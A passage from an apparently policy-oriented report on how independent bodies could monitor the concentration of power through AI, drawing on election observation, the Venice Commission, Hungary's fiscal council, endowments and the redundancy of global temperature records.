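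The visits may have changed the course of the election. Kocharian won 49.48 percent in the first round and needed more than 50 to avoid a run-off, which he went on to win. Observers had visited 748 of 1,763 polling stations, or about 42 percent. If each visit lowered his share at that station by 5.9 points, the visits lowered his national share by roughly 0.42 × 5.9, or 2.5 points, and without observers he would have won outright with about 52 percent. This estimate is rough because it treats large and small polling stations alike.

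Observers were not assigned to stations truly at random. They reached 70 percent of the stations in the capital, Yerevan, but only 26 percent in the Shirak region. If Kocharian was less popular in the capital, part of the difference would not be due to observers. Hyde controlled for whether a station was urban and whether it was near Nagorno-Karabakh, the disputed territory Kocharian came from, and still found an effect of 5.5 points.

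A lower vote for Kocharian does not prove there was less fraud. *Report on the Identification of Electoral Irregularities by Statistical Methods* points out that foreign observers may have affected the result indirectly, for example by making opposition supporters feel safer voting. Some of the fraud may also have moved to stations without observers, which would exaggerate the difference. Observers did not stop all of the fraud, since they reported significant irregularities at more than a tenth of the stations they visited.

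A monitor could use a stricter version of this design. If 200 police forces agreed to accept visits and the monitor chose 50 by lot each year, it could compare how often officers in the visited and unvisited forces run AI searches without the required approval. But each force would have to publish its own figures, and a drop in recorded searches might only mean that officers had stopped recording them.

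### When observers soften their verdicts

Observers also have to report what they see. Kelley (2009), in *D-Minus Elections*, examined 591 observation missions. After allowing as far as possible for the irregularities in each vote, she found that endorsements also reflected the interests of the observers' member states or donors, the risk of violence and the wish to encourage democracy.

Dodsworth (2018), in *Double standards*, uses Kelley's names for three of these biases. Each could affect a monitor of AI power concentration.

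| Bias | At an election | In a report on AI power |
|---|---|---|
| Special relationship | Observers go easy on an ally or an aid recipient | The monitor goes easy on a country that supplies its funders with chips |
| Progress | They excuse a bad election because the last one was worse | It praises a ministry's first list of AI systems, though the list omits the police |
| Stability | They avoid alleging fraud in case riots follow | It delays a finding that could upset the stock market |

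Dodsworth examined 633 elections with Western observers between 1991 and 2012. The observers were less likely to allege significant fraud in sub-Saharan Africa than at elections of the same quality elsewhere. Progress bias partly explains the gap up to 2001. From 2002, observers were more reluctant to allege fraud where violence was likely, but this does not explain why they treated Africa differently. Contrary to Dodsworth's expectation, observers were more likely to allege fraud in countries that received more foreign aid.

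Lenient assessments can damage observers' credibility. In 2017, international observers cautiously endorsed Kenya's presidential election. The country's Supreme Court later annulled it because the process had not been transparent or verifiable enough, though the court did not find that anyone had committed fraud.

A monitor could reduce these biases by not giving an overall verdict. If it reports that courts approved 60 percent of a police force's AI searches, a sympathetic director has less room for judgement than when choosing between "flawed" and "a step forward". The monitor could also include its thresholds in its published method, so that 60 percent receives the same description in Denmark as in Hungary.

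### Two verdicts on Azerbaijan

On October 9, 2013, Ilham Aliyev won a third term as president of Azerbaijan with about 85 percent of the vote. ODIHR, which had been in the country for six weeks, found that restrictions on speech, assembly and association had prevented a fair contest. Its observers gave the count a negative rating at 58 percent of the polling stations where they watched it. Delegations from the European Parliament and the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, which had arrived shortly before the vote, described the process around election day as free, fair and transparent.

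The disagreement was unusually visible. ODIHR and the OSCE's own parliamentarians coordinate their work and give a joint preliminary statement under an agreement summarised by ACE Project, an online library on elections. They did so in Azerbaijan, but the other two delegations were free to issue their own statement, and Aliyev's government could quote whichever it preferred.

Part of the difference came from method. A delegation that spends a few days in a country may honestly report orderly queues but miss what long-term observers saw earlier, such as a candidate losing access to television. But the Council of Europe's assembly also had a corruption problem. In January 2013 it rejected a critical report on Azerbaijan's political prisoners by 125 votes to 79. Italian prosecutors later accused Luca Volontè, an Italian who had led one of the assembly's largest political groups, of taking more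 than €2 million to support Azerbaijan's interests there. A Milan court convicted him of bribery in January 2021, in a ruling open to appeal.

The assembly appointed three outside investigators, two of them former judges of the European Court of Human Rights. In April 2018 they reported strong suspicions that several current and former members had acted corruptly in Azerbaijan's favour. The assembly then barred more than a dozen former members from its premises for life. Readers could no longer assume that the 2013 verdict was honest, although none of this proves that it was bought.

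ODIHR is harder to corrupt through bribery because its figures come from hundreds of observer forms. Someone who bribed the head of a mission might get milder wording, but would have trouble changing a figure from 58 percent to 20 percent without other staff noticing. A monitor should have the same protection, and politicians should not write its findings.

Azerbaijan limited ODIHR more directly before its next parliamentary election, in November 2015. It said it would accept only six long-term and up to 125 short-term observers, and ODIHR cancelled its mission. An American official backed ODIHR and urged Azerbaijan to invite it without restrictions (Raufoglu, *US calls on Azerbaijan to offer an unrestricted invitation for ODIHR*). The Council of Europe's assembly sent a delegation anyway and was fairly positive about the vote, and this time ODIHR had no mission there to contradict it.

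### Friendly observers

More than 20 groups observed Azerbaijan's 2013 election. Some governments invite friendly groups, or send them to their allies, to praise elections that serious observers are likely to criticise. Scholars call these groups "zombie monitors". According to *International Influences on Elections in New Multiparty States* (Kelley, 2012), Russia, for instance, has supported observation by the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet countries, to endorse its own view of elections in the region. The number of zombie monitors continued to grow between 2000 and 2020, while the number of high-quality organisations levelled off.

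Friendly observers can help a government even if few people believe them. Suppose it admits one serious mission and nine friendly groups. State television can truthfully report that nine of the ten foreign missions approved of the election, and a foreign newspaper may write that observers disagreed. A voter would have to look up ten unfamiliar organisations to learn that only the serious mission had stayed for six weeks.

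Established observers have tried to distinguish themselves through the Declaration of Principles for International Election Observation, which they launched at the United Nations in 2005. The declaration requires organisations to disclose their funding and tells missions not to accept money from the government whose election they observe. But a group with a respectable name can endorse it without following it.

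AI companies could use the same tactic more cheaply. A company could pay for an "AI openness index" that counts the free models it releases but leaves out its chips, or fund three institutes that each publish a different market share. An honest monitor could not prevent this, but it could publish its raw data and calculations and challenge the others to do the same. Journalists could then quickly tell it apart from the others.

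### The Venice Commission

The Venice Commission, formally the European Commission for Democracy through Law, has advised on constitutions and laws since 1990. Its members are mostly professors and senior judges. Governments appoint them for four years, but they serve as individuals and may not take instructions. Governments, parliaments, the EU, ODIHR and Council of Europe bodies can all ask for an opinion, so a country may face a review its government did not want. A few members usually study the law, visit the country and draft an opinion, which the full Commission then discusses and adopts.

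The Venice Commission's June 2016 opinion on Poland's Police Act shows how it might assess a law on AI. A committee of the Council of Europe's assembly asked for the opinion, which examined new amendments that let the police and other services collect data about people's calls and internet use without prior court approval. Courts received reports only every six months. The Commission concluded that the safeguards were too weak to prevent excessive surveillance, and recommended tighter conditions for collecting the data and effective independent oversight.

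If a parliament passed a law letting the president's office use AI to search every police camera system, the Commission could ask much the same questions about it.

| Polish Police Act | AI law |
|---|---|
| When may officers collect the data? | For what purposes may the president's office run a search? |
| Who outside the police reviews the collection? | Which court approves a search, and can it refuse? |
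| How can a person complain? | Does a person ever learn of a search, and who can order the office to delete the results? |

An opinion like this would show that the president had gained control of the police systems, a change the HHI does not capture. It would also be easier to defend than an expert's score, because anyone can compare it with the text of the law. But because the Commission would see only the law, it could not know how many searches the office ran or whether a secret decree had already allowed them.

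The Commission also cannot penalise a government that ignores it. In May 2024, eight years after the Polish opinion, the European Court of Human Rights found that Poland's surveillance rules still violated the right to private life. Kelley's review suggests that governments are more likely to follow legal advice when they stand to gain something. The OSCE and the Council of Europe could not persuade Estonia and Latvia to change their election laws until NATO membership was at stake. Such incentives can also fail. Slovakia's prime minister Vladimír Mečiar resisted changing an electoral law even though the EU had tied the change to membership.

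### The American withdrawals of January 2026

On January 7, 2026, President Trump listed 66 organisations for the United States to leave, including the Venice Commission and several other bodies that monitor governments or assess evidence for them.

| Body | Work | On the list? |
|---|---|---|
| Venice Commission | Opinions on laws and constitutions | Yes |
| International IDEA | Data on democracy and elections | Yes |
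| Freedom Online Coalition | Joint government statements on internet freedom | Yes |
| UN climate panel (IPCC) | Reviews of climate research | Yes |
| OSCE, including ODIHR | Election observation | No |
| OECD | Statistics and peer review | No |

These withdrawals do less damage than the aid cuts did to Freedom House, because other members can keep the organisations going. The Venice Commission can still give opinions on Polish or Turkish law without an American member. But if it criticised an American law on AI, it would have less standing in Washington, and the government could say that it had already rejected the Commission's authority. A government can also avoid scrutiny without leaving an organisation. The United States remained in the OSCE and kept its vote on the budget, but did not invite ODIHR's observers.

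### What an AI observer could visit

The Copenhagen promise would be worth copying in a stronger form. A law could give the monitor access to certain ministries on published dates for ten years, without a new invitation for each visit. Governments could require the same access from AI companies in procurement contracts. If a ministry or company refused a visit, the monitor would report the refusal and publish whatever it could learn from outside.

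If a ministry refused a monitor, that would mean little at first, because nobody would expect it to accept. The same was once true of refusing election observers. In 1958 the Organization of American States and the United Nations both turned down a request for observers from the Cuban dictator Fulgencio Batista. By 2006 observers attended more than 80 percent of the world's elections, and people took a refusal as a sign that a government had something to hide. Hyde argues that this happened because governments wanted the aid, investment and prestige that went to democracies, so even some that planned to cheat felt they had to invite observers. AI companies might accept a monitor for similar reasons, if large customers or insurers preferred companies that did.

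ODIHR's published method and its practice of staying for weeks would both transfer easily to an AI monitor. An observer who spends two months in a police control room will see how officers behave on an ordinary night, while a half-day delegation will probably see a demonstration. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could play a similar role inside companies, if their contracts let them publish.

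AI use inside a ministry or company is harder to observe than an election, which takes place on a known date at known addresses. Armenia had fewer than 1,800 polling stations, and anyone with a list could notice if one was missing from the results. Outsiders have no such list of AI systems, and the systems can be used at any time. An officer can run an AI search in seconds from an ordinary desk, and a visitor watching may not recognise it.

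To monitor AI, observers could check a system's own records in place of some of the work they do at polling stations. At some elections, they already check the official total with a "quick count" of results from a sample of polling stations. Similarly, a monitor could draw 300 AI searches at random from a police log and ask to see the court's approval for each. If 1 percent of all the searches lacked approval, the chance of finding none in the sample would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. A sample with no unapproved searches would therefore be fairly good evidence that the true rate was below 1 percent.

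The calculation assumes that the log is complete. A president who wanted to track an opponent could order the search on a second system that keeps no log, and the sample would contain no trace of it. The monitor would probably learn of that system only through someone who worked on it, an invoice or a court case.

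## How the hosts compare

None of the nine candidates would pass all seven tests, and a host's main weakness often has the same source as its main strength. For example, because the FTC is part of the US government, it can demand a company's contracts, but the president can also dismiss its commissioners.

| Host | Mandate | Access to data | Independence from governments | Independence from AI companies | Durable funding | Speed | Standing |
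|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical agencies | Businesses, not police or armies | Can compel firms, but must hide dominant ones' figures | President fired the BLS head in a day | Tax-funded | Yearly votes; BLS shrinking | Surveys every two weeks | Governments and markets use the figures |
| Competition authorities | Markets; lobbying only indirectly | Contracts and internal documents | Governments removed leaders in 2025 | Tax-funded, but a CMA chair came from Amazon | Government budgets | A year for the FTC's AI study | Findings can lead to new laws |
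| AI safety institutes | What models can do | Unreleased models, by consent | Inside government departments | Need companies' goodwill | No founding statute in Britain or the US | Tests before release | Britain's prime minister acted on a warning |
| OECD | Policy, if no member objects | Governments' and companies' own answers | Any member can block a monitor | Mostly public money | 38 members share the cost | Yearly data; slow peer reviews | Strong among members; China is outside |
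| UN scientific panel | AI, except military uses | Published research | No veto, but a majority can narrow its terms | Four members work for large US technology companies | Donations | Briefs within weeks | Almost every country votes; the US objects |
| V-Dem | Democracy and limits on rulers | Experts' judgement | Swedish public money | No ban on their donations | Budget fell 40 percent in a year | Yearly | Scores make news; critics suspect gloomy experts |
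| Stanford and Epoch AI | Free to choose | Public sources and estimates | Stanford has federal grants to lose | OpenAI paid for an Epoch AI test | Gifts and contracts | Yearly index; Epoch AI updates more often | The UN panel uses their figures |
| Freedom House | Political freedom, including online | Local researchers, some anonymous | US grants paid for most of its work | Google and Meta donate | Lost over 80 percent of its programmes | Yearly | Says companies cite its reports |
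| Election observers and legal bodies | Elections and laws | Invited visits; texts of laws | All 57 OSCE members must approve its budget | No known dependence | States pay for most observers | Findings the day after a vote | Refusing observers looks suspicious |

### Powers, money and mandates

National bodies that can force companies to answer tend to be exposed to government control, as the removals at the FTC and the CMA showed. *The sad myth of independent agencies*, a commentary from the American think tank AEI, describes an order directing the heads of independent agencies to align their priorities with the administration's. This exposure is hard to avoid because only a legislature can grant the power to compel answers, and it usually gives that power to part of the state.

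The EU AI Office can compel developers to hand over data, and no single national government can dismiss its leaders. The British and American safety institutes sit inside national government departments and have no such power over developers. A monitor that accepts a government host should therefore insist on the power to demand data. Otherwise it will take on political risk for little benefit.

A host's funding is a better guide to its independence than its legal form. Bodies outside government often take money from AI companies, as Epoch AI and Freedom House have. V-Dem is an exception, funded mainly by Swedish public bodies. Freedom House, though a private charity, long depended more on one government's money than the OECD does.

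Most mandates cover markets, the risks of AI models or the health of democracy, but not the links among them. Suppose a cloud company pays for a president's campaign and then wins the contract to run police AI systems, and the president later takes personal command of those systems. A competition authority might examine the contract, a safety institute could test the model, and V-Dem's experts could rate the limits on the president, but nobody would be responsible for reporting how each step led to the next.

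The FTC's study of the electricity and gas companies, begun in 1928, came close to this kind of monitoring. Stanford and Epoch AI could attempt it without anyone's permission. For most hosts, a narrow mandate is probably easier to fix than a lack of data or money, because a single instruction from a legislature or decision by a charity's board could widen it. The OECD's mandate is harder to change because any member can object.

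### Who could measure what

For now, Epoch AI is best placed to measure computing power because it needs nobody's cooperation. The FTC would do better if Congress ordered it to report yearly, as it does on ethanol, because the agency could also see the terms on which developers rent chips. The safety institutes are the natural choice for model access, if they are allowed to publish the dates.

None of the nine hosts is well suited to monitoring state contracts. A national audit office, which checks how public bodies spent their money, would be better. Such offices operate in more than 150 countries (Kopits, *Independent Fiscal Institutions*, 2011). An audit office could add up what all parts of a government paid for AI and publish only the percentage that went to the three largest suppliers. Publishing that figure need not reveal any secret contract. The office would first need a definition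 of AI spending, and auditors' access to intelligence services' accounts varies by country.

Freedom House has the best contacts for counting the agencies that use AI to track people, especially in countries whose governments would never answer a questionnaire, but it would need new funding first. V-Dem's experts would be better at judging whether anyone could stop a leader from misusing AI tracking systems.

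Monitoring political influence requires the least legal power, because many lobbying and election registers are public. A university team could match the entries to AI companies and their owners, as long as it took no money from them. The FTC could ask companies about gifts that the registers omit, if Congress told it to.

### Hungary's fiscal council

A publicly funded monitor would have to criticise the government that pays for it, as fiscal councils already do. These are small, non-partisan bodies that check a government's budget plans and forecasts but cannot force it to change them. The OECD's *Independent fiscal institutions* reports that 29 of its 38 member countries have at least one. They can be cheap. The European Commission's *Capacity and tasks of independent fiscal institutions in the EU* (2025) gives a median staff of 6.5 and a median budget of around €900,000.

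Hungary's council had strong protection on paper. A November 2008 law gave its three members non-renewable nine-year terms, longer than two parliamentary terms, and allowed their removal only for cause. Public institutions had two weeks to hand over any data the council requested, even confidential data. Parliament elected the members unanimously, according to Kopits, who chaired the council.

In 2010 Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party came to power with a two-thirds majority. MTI's *Fiscal Council says 2011 budget lacks transparency* (2010) reports that in November the council complained that the draft budget for 2011 did not show in enough detail how the government had arrived at its main figures. The council also judged the medium-term projections grossly optimistic. A Fidesz member of parliament then proposed cutting the council's funding to a tiny fraction of its request, and the government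 proposed disbanding its office. The heads of the Swedish, British and Dutch fiscal institutions protested, and more than 700 Hungarian academics and public figures signed a petition. By the end of the year the council had lost its technical staff and all its funding, cuts that the government said were meant to save money.

Kopits is not a neutral witness, because he lost his post, but *Uncertain times in Hungary* (2012), a post on the economics blog Mainly Macro, also says the government "effectively abolished" the council. The size of the budget cut is less certain. *Fiscal council of Hungary*, a WordDisk copy of a Wikipedia article, says the budget was cut from 835 million forints to 10 million.

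László Domokos, then president of Hungary's State Audit Office, wrote instead that the council had received "strengthened mandates". He had a point, though he was not neutral either, since his office gave him a seat on the new council. The new body had an unpaid part-time chair and no staff, but it gained the power to veto the budget. Gizińska explains in *Magyar's first 100 days in office* that a refusal could have led to the dissolution of parliament. When Fidesz lost power in 2026, its appointees on the council therefore had considerable leverage over the new government. That July, the government used its own two-thirds majority to abolish the veto. The council had shown some independence from Orbán, criticising his spending before the election, according to IntelliNews' *Hungary's Fiscal Council warns severe austerity needed after election-year spending binge*.

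A monitor should not have the power to veto decisions, because that would give a government more reason to fill it with loyalists and the next government more reason to remove them.

The governor of Hungary's central bank kept his post despite attempts to oust him, because they would have broken an EU treaty and the European Central Bank objected. A monitor facing an overwhelming majority would similarly need a commitment that the majority could not repeal alone. But Kopits warns that citizens may reject a watchdog imposed from abroad, so a treaty should protect a monitor that already has support at home.

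### What the OECD prescribes, and what governments adopt

Most of the 22 principles in the OECD's *Principles for Independent Fiscal Institutions* would suit a monitor just as well. The law should specify the leader's term, preferably longer than an electoral cycle, and the grounds and procedure for dismissal. The institution should be able to start its own studies, see all relevant information in time and publish in its own name, with release dates for major reports fixed in advance. Its budget should match its tasks, preferably with commitments for several years, and outside experts should evaluate its work.

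These principles are recommendations that no court enforces, but they are useful for checking a draft law. The OECD (2025) checked a bill for a fiscal council in Northern Ireland against them and found that it did not provide for the council to engage with the media or the wider public. A monitor's sponsors could ask for a similar check before a legislature votes.

Governments seem to adopt protections that cost little money before they protect funding. According to the European Commission, only the French institution among the EU's 31 lacks a formal right to communicate freely, and around half have a law that forbids them to take instructions. Very few have legal protection for their funding. Malta links funding to inflation, Latvia requires enough money for a certain number of activities, and Portugal allows cuts only in exceptional circumstances.

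EU governments had until the end of 2025 to write stronger safeguards into national law. According to the European Fiscal Board's *Transposition of the revised national budgetary frameworks directive* (2026), which surveyed the institutions themselves, some governments had taken a minimalist approach or done nothing.

### How far legal protection works

A director with a long, non-renewable term cannot win reappointment by softening a finding, but the term does not protect the director if parliament abolishes the post. A rule that allows dismissal only for cause works if courts enforce it and the government lacks the votes to change it. Hungary's government had the votes, and in the United States *Trump v. Slaughter* has ended this protection for most heads of independent regulatory agencies. The president could not directly control a monitor inside Congress, where the Congressional Budget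 Office sits, but the congressional majority could.

Multi-year budgets protect better against gradual cuts than against abolition. Governments in Canada and Sweden cut or threatened their councils' funding after critical reports, according to Kopits. A rule like Malta's would have kept the BLS from losing a fifth of its purchasing power since 2009, unless Congress had repealed the rule. Fewer than half of parliamentary budget offices in OECD countries have their own budget line, and even fewer have multi-year funding commitments, according to Nicol in *Independent Fiscal Councils*.

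A monitor's right to publish causes a government no difficulty until the findings are unwelcome. The right is most useful when publication dates are fixed, so that everyone can see a delay, and when the monitor also has a right to data. But the European Commission found that a legal right to information "by no means guarantees" timely and complete access.

Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, tested whether legal independence predicts independence in practice. They studied 87 regulators in Western Europe, including competition, energy and financial authorities, and scored each one's founding rules on matters such as terms and dismissal. Since they could not observe political interference directly, they used two signs of it: how often an agency's chief left within six months of a change of government, and how quickly chiefs turned over overall.

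Agencies with stronger legal protection were more independent in practice, but the effect was modest. An increase of one standard deviation in legal protection raised actual independence by around 0.2, about a quarter of the standard deviation among the agencies. The same increase in the rule of law, roughly the difference between Spain and the United Kingdom, had by far the largest effect, an estimated 0.5. Agencies were also more independent where more parties or institutions had to agree before a government could act. In Hungary after 2010, by contrast, one party could change the constitution alone.

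These results suggest that a monitor's sponsors should choose the country before they refine the statute. But they are weak evidence about the effect of funding, because Hanretty and Koop's index gives very little weight to who funds an agency. It does so because the funding provision was only loosely related to the other legal protections. Their measure of independence could also be misleading, since an agency head who kept the job for ten years by never contradicting a minister would count as independent.

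### What an endowment would cost

An endowment would let a monitor pay its costs from investment income instead of relying on yearly decisions by a parliament or a donor. If the monitor costs $5 million a year and draws 4 percent of the fund annually, it needs a fund of $125 million. The fund keeps its value only if it earns at least 4 percent a year above inflation, after fees. At 3 percent, the same spending would exhaust the fund in about 47 years.

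A market crash would reduce the monitor's income much sooner. If the fund lost a fifth of its value, a 4 percent draw would bring in only $4 million. The monitor should base its spending on the fund's average value over several years and keep a cash reserve.

A smaller monitor would need a far smaller endowment. At a 4% annual yield, $37.5 million would cover V-Dem's recent budget of about $1.5 million a year. The $85 million that Freedom House hopes to raise would yield $3.4 million a year if Freedom House invested all of it.

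The choice of investments matters more for this monitor than for most charities. The big AI companies make up about a third of the American stock market, so an ordinary index fund would put about a third of the monitor's money into companies it watches. The monitor's income would then rise as those companies became more powerful. To avoid this, it would have to exclude their shares and accept lower returns in years when they did well.

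A donor who has given an endowment without conditions can no longer threaten to withhold next year's grant. But a government could still tax the endowment or freeze its accounts, and the trustees could divert the money in an emergency, as Freedom House did with its general funds. The endowment's deed should therefore restrict spending to the monitor.

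## One monitor or several

An endowment and a good statute make a single monitor harder to silence, but a government that overcomes these protections silences the only source of the figures. Several monitors with separate hosts would reduce that risk, though they would cost more and sometimes disagree in public. Global temperature is a good test case because at least eight groups measure it, and recent trouble at one shows how much of its work the others can replace.

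### The case for one monitor

A single monitor would publish one series of figures under one set of definitions, so readers could compare each year with the last. Today they have to choose between conflicting figures, such as the two estimates of how much AI computing capacity Google, Microsoft and Amazon own. The companies can quote the lower estimate and their critics the higher one, much as Azerbaijan's government could choose between election observers' verdicts on its 2013 vote.

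One monitor would also have clearer authority. A judge or journalist would know where to find the official figure, and everyone would know who was responsible if it was wrong. *The Challenge of Multiple Accountability*, a study of public bodies that answer to several overseers, traces this idea to a dispute from the early 1940s, in which Herman Finer argued that democratic government needs clear lines of command and control.

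Cost is another argument for a single monitor. If a good monitor needs $5 million a year, three need $15 million, or each must run on about $1.7 million. Few people can read both a chip maker's accounts and a surveillance law, and the three monitors would compete to hire them. AI companies would also receive three questionnaires instead of one, which would give them an excuse not to answer any.

### The case for a network

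The political scientist Martin Landau made a well-known case for overlap in government in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). He begins with an airliner whose rudder failed in flight, which the pilot landed safely by compensating with other features of the aircraft. An airliner is reliable because it has many parts that seem unnecessary when nothing goes wrong.

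Landau thought that public administration needed the same margin. *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) quotes his warning that an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect error. Argentina's official inflation figures are an example, since the best evidence against them came from an economist who collected prices online.

A network could also reach more data, because no single host has every kind of access. A monitor in Brussels might obtain documents through the EU AI Office, one in Washington could use reports that Congress required companies to file, and a charity with informants could learn about secret police systems.

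The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied arrangements of this kind, which she called polycentric. *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change* (Ostrom, 2010) quotes the original 1961 definition, "many centers of decision making that are formally independent of each other". Critics at the time thought it was chaotic for a typical American city region to have dozens of local governments. Ostrom and her colleagues compared police departments that served similar neighbourhoods, and never found a large department that gave citizens better direct services than the smaller ones in the same region. In her view, the main advantages of polycentric systems are that their members can watch one another, learn from one another's mistakes and adapt.

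Ostrom's police studies, however, support giving each monitor its own speciality more than they support the overlap Landau favours. Across 80 metropolitan areas, two departments rarely provided the same service to the same people, whereas monitors that check one another must measure some of the same things. Baldwin, Thiel and colleagues caution in *Empirical Research on Polycentric Governance* that people often assume polycentric systems work well, despite critical gaps in the research.

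### How much protection three monitors give

Suppose that each of three monitors has a 10 percent chance of failing in any year, where failing means that it stops publishing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail in the same year is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or one in a thousand. Now suppose that 30 percent of each monitor's risk comes from a common cause, such as the closure of a foundation that funds all three. This event has a probability of 0.03 and disables every monitor at once. Each monitor also keeps a separate risk of 0.07, so the chance of losing all three is about

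0.03 + 0.07³ = 0.0303

This is about thirty times higher. Over ten years, the chance of at least one year without any monitor rises from about 1 percent to more than 25 percent.

Adding monitors hardly helps once they share a weakness. The table gives the yearly chance that all of them fail.

| Number of monitors | No shared risk | 10% of risk shared | 30% of risk shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
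| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 3.0% |
| 10 | Almost zero | 1.0% | 3.0% |

Two monitors that share a tenth of their risk are safer than ten that share almost a third of theirs. Separate funders and jurisdictions therefore matter more than the number of monitors.

The inputs are illustrative, because nobody has counted enough failures of such bodies to estimate a rate. The shared part of the risk could easily exceed 30 percent for monitors in one country, since the American aid freeze of 2025 hit many organisations on the same day. The calculation also counts a network as working while one monitor remains, but monitors can check each other only if at least two remain. With three monitors, the chance that fewer than two remain is 2.8 percent if their failures are independent, and about 4.4 percent with the common cause.

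### How closely the temperature records agree

Six groups publish global temperatures every month: NASA, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), Britain's Met Office with the University of East Anglia, Japan's weather agency, the EU's Copernicus service, and Berkeley Earth, an American non-profit. The annual figures include two more records, one of them Chinese.

The eight groups' estimates of warming since the late nineteenth century ranged from 1.33 to 1.53°C for 2025 (Hausfather, 2026, *State of the climate*). Most of the difference came from the early decades, when measurements were sparse and each group filled the gaps in its own way. Hausfather then applied a common baseline, which narrowed the range by 60 percent, to 1.39 to 1.47°C, without any group having to change its method.

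The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency, combines the eight records into one figure. It takes each record's difference from the average for 1981–2010, adds 0.69°C for the warming before then, and averages the results. For 2025, WMO (2026) gave 1.44°C, with an uncertainty of 0.13°C either way. The 0.69°C is uncertain by 0.12°C. If the WMO combined the errors in the usual way, by adding their squares and taking the square root, the spread among the eight records contributed only about 0.05°C. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from one number that all eight share, and adding a ninth record would not make that number more certain.

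Having several producers has helped settle disputes. All the groups must adjust raw readings, for example when a weather station moves, and critics suspected that the adjustments created the warming. The physicist Richard Muller, who doubted the existing records, founded Berkeley Earth to redo the analysis with more stations and a new method. Its early funders included a foundation set up by the oil businessman Charles Koch. In 2011 the team reported that land had warmed by about as much as the older records showed.

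A second dispute began in 2015, when NOAA revised its ocean temperatures and an apparent slowdown in warming largely disappeared. The chair of the House science committee subpoenaed NOAA's internal communications. Two years later, a team led by Hausfather built separate ocean records from buoys, satellites and floating sensors, and all three supported the revision. Neither result persuaded every critic, but each gave undecided readers evidence beyond the original agency's own claims.

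Three groups that use satellites to measure air temperature a few kilometres up still disagree. One finds about as much warming as the surface records do, while the other two find considerably less since the early 2000s.

Monitors of AI power would probably agree less closely than the surface temperature records do. Temperature is a physical quantity, and thousands of weather stations share their readings. AI companies, by contrast, keep many of the relevant facts secret, and no instrument can measure whether a parliament could stop a president.

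### When one producer is in trouble

The temperature records are also less independent than they look. In September 2024, Hurricane Helene flooded Asheville, North Carolina, where NOAA keeps its climate data. NOAA (2024) told users that all the data archived there was inaccessible, and its monthly global report came out about two weeks late. NASA's figures were also late because NASA uses some of NOAA's data, according to Axios (2024).

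A longer failure began in August 2025, when NOAA's main archive started leaving out nearly all observations from China, Kazakhstan, Spain and several other places, although the weather stations there were still working. NASA's *GISS Surface Temperature Analysis (GISTEMP v4)*, which takes its land readings from that archive, still lacked recent data from various countries in mid-November. Berkeley Earth's *September 2025 Temperature Update* (2025) used other sources to fill some of the gaps, but the uncertainty of its land average rose to roughly a 50-year high.

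Even one blogger could produce a usable estimate of global temperature. *September global surface TempLS up 0.051°C from August* (2025) added Japanese data and reached 2,414 stations outside the United States, though the blogger would normally have waited for 3,200. In both that estimate and Berkeley Earth's, it was the third-warmest September on record. The network was weakened but kept working because some members had another way to get station data.

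Epoch AI's database of models is the AI equivalent of NOAA's archive. Stanford's AI Index uses data from it, and the UN panel gets that data through the Index. A network of monitors would need at least one member that did not use Epoch's database.

Political pressure on the American producers has so far affected how they describe their results more than the results themselves. NASA's six-paragraph announcement of the 2025 figures did not mention climate change, which the previous year's announcement had attributed to human activity (Hürriyet Daily News' *NASA reports record heat but omits reference to climate change* (2026)). But NASA ranked 2025 as the second-warmest year, higher than NOAA and Copernicus, which ranked it third. Readers could still get the explanation for the warming from the other producers.

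Outsiders have also taken over some of what the US government dropped. Salon's *Scientists resist Trump's war on climate data* (2026) reports that Climate Central, a non-profit with about 50 staff, revived NOAA's list of billion-dollar disasters and often rehired the scientists who had worked on such projects. Former NOAA employees rebuilt a public information site that the government had closed (Neuman's *Ex-NOAA employees re-create a valuable climate data site shut down by Trump* (2026)). When NOAA ended its support for a yearly Arctic report in August 2026, the report lost its coordinating editor, web development and video production. Most of its authors were volunteers, though, and the editors still planned to publish in December (KYUK's *NOAA is ending support for a key climate report* (2026)).

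Editors and websites are much easier to replace than measurements. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (2026) draws on more than 40 datasets and warns that funding decisions threaten ocean and satellite observations. If those observations stopped, Climate Central could not launch a satellite to replace them. Similarly, a charity that took over a government's AI monitor could not compel companies to answer its questions.

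### A workable division of work

A network could start with three publishers in different jurisdictions, for example a non-profit such as Epoch AI in the United States, a university team such as V-Dem in Europe, and a research institute in India, Brazil or Japan. Each would have its own board and lawyers, and no two would share a largest funder. Each indicator would have one lead publisher and at least one other to check it.

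| Indicator | Leads | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | US publisher | Both others, with their own estimates |
| Model access | US publisher | European publisher |
| State contracts | Third publisher | US publisher |
| Surveillance use | European publisher | Third publisher |
| Political influence | Third publisher | European publisher |

All three could estimate computing power from public sources. Duplicating the search for informants inside police forces would cost more and put more people at risk, so for that work the checker would instead review a sample of the evidence.

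Before the first edition, the publishers would have to agree on the date of the count, the unit of computing power, and whether to count rented chips under the owner or the user. Each could still publish its preferred measure if it also published one under the shared definition, as is possible with the temperature groups' figures. The separate measures matter because a bad shared definition would skew all three publishers' figures in the same way.

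Each publisher would keep a full copy of the others' public data, code and methods, and update it with every release. The licence would let any publisher continue another's series. Confidential sources need different treatment, and their names could stay with the publisher they trusted. An encrypted copy of the names could be kept abroad, with a key that two people must use together.

The last part is a rule for disagreement. If two estimates under the shared definition differed by more than five percentage points, or if one showed concentration rising and the other showed it falling, the publishers would have 30 days to explain why in a joint note, but they would not have to change their figures to agree. Suppose one publisher estimates that the three largest owners of computing power hold 57 percent of it, and another estimates 67 percent. In their note, they might attribute four points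 of the difference to different dates and three to leased data centres, and leave three unexplained.

The median would be a safer headline number than the WMO's average. If two publishers report 57 and 58 percent and a government forces the third to report 30, the average falls to about 48, but the median is still 57.

### The network under two shocks

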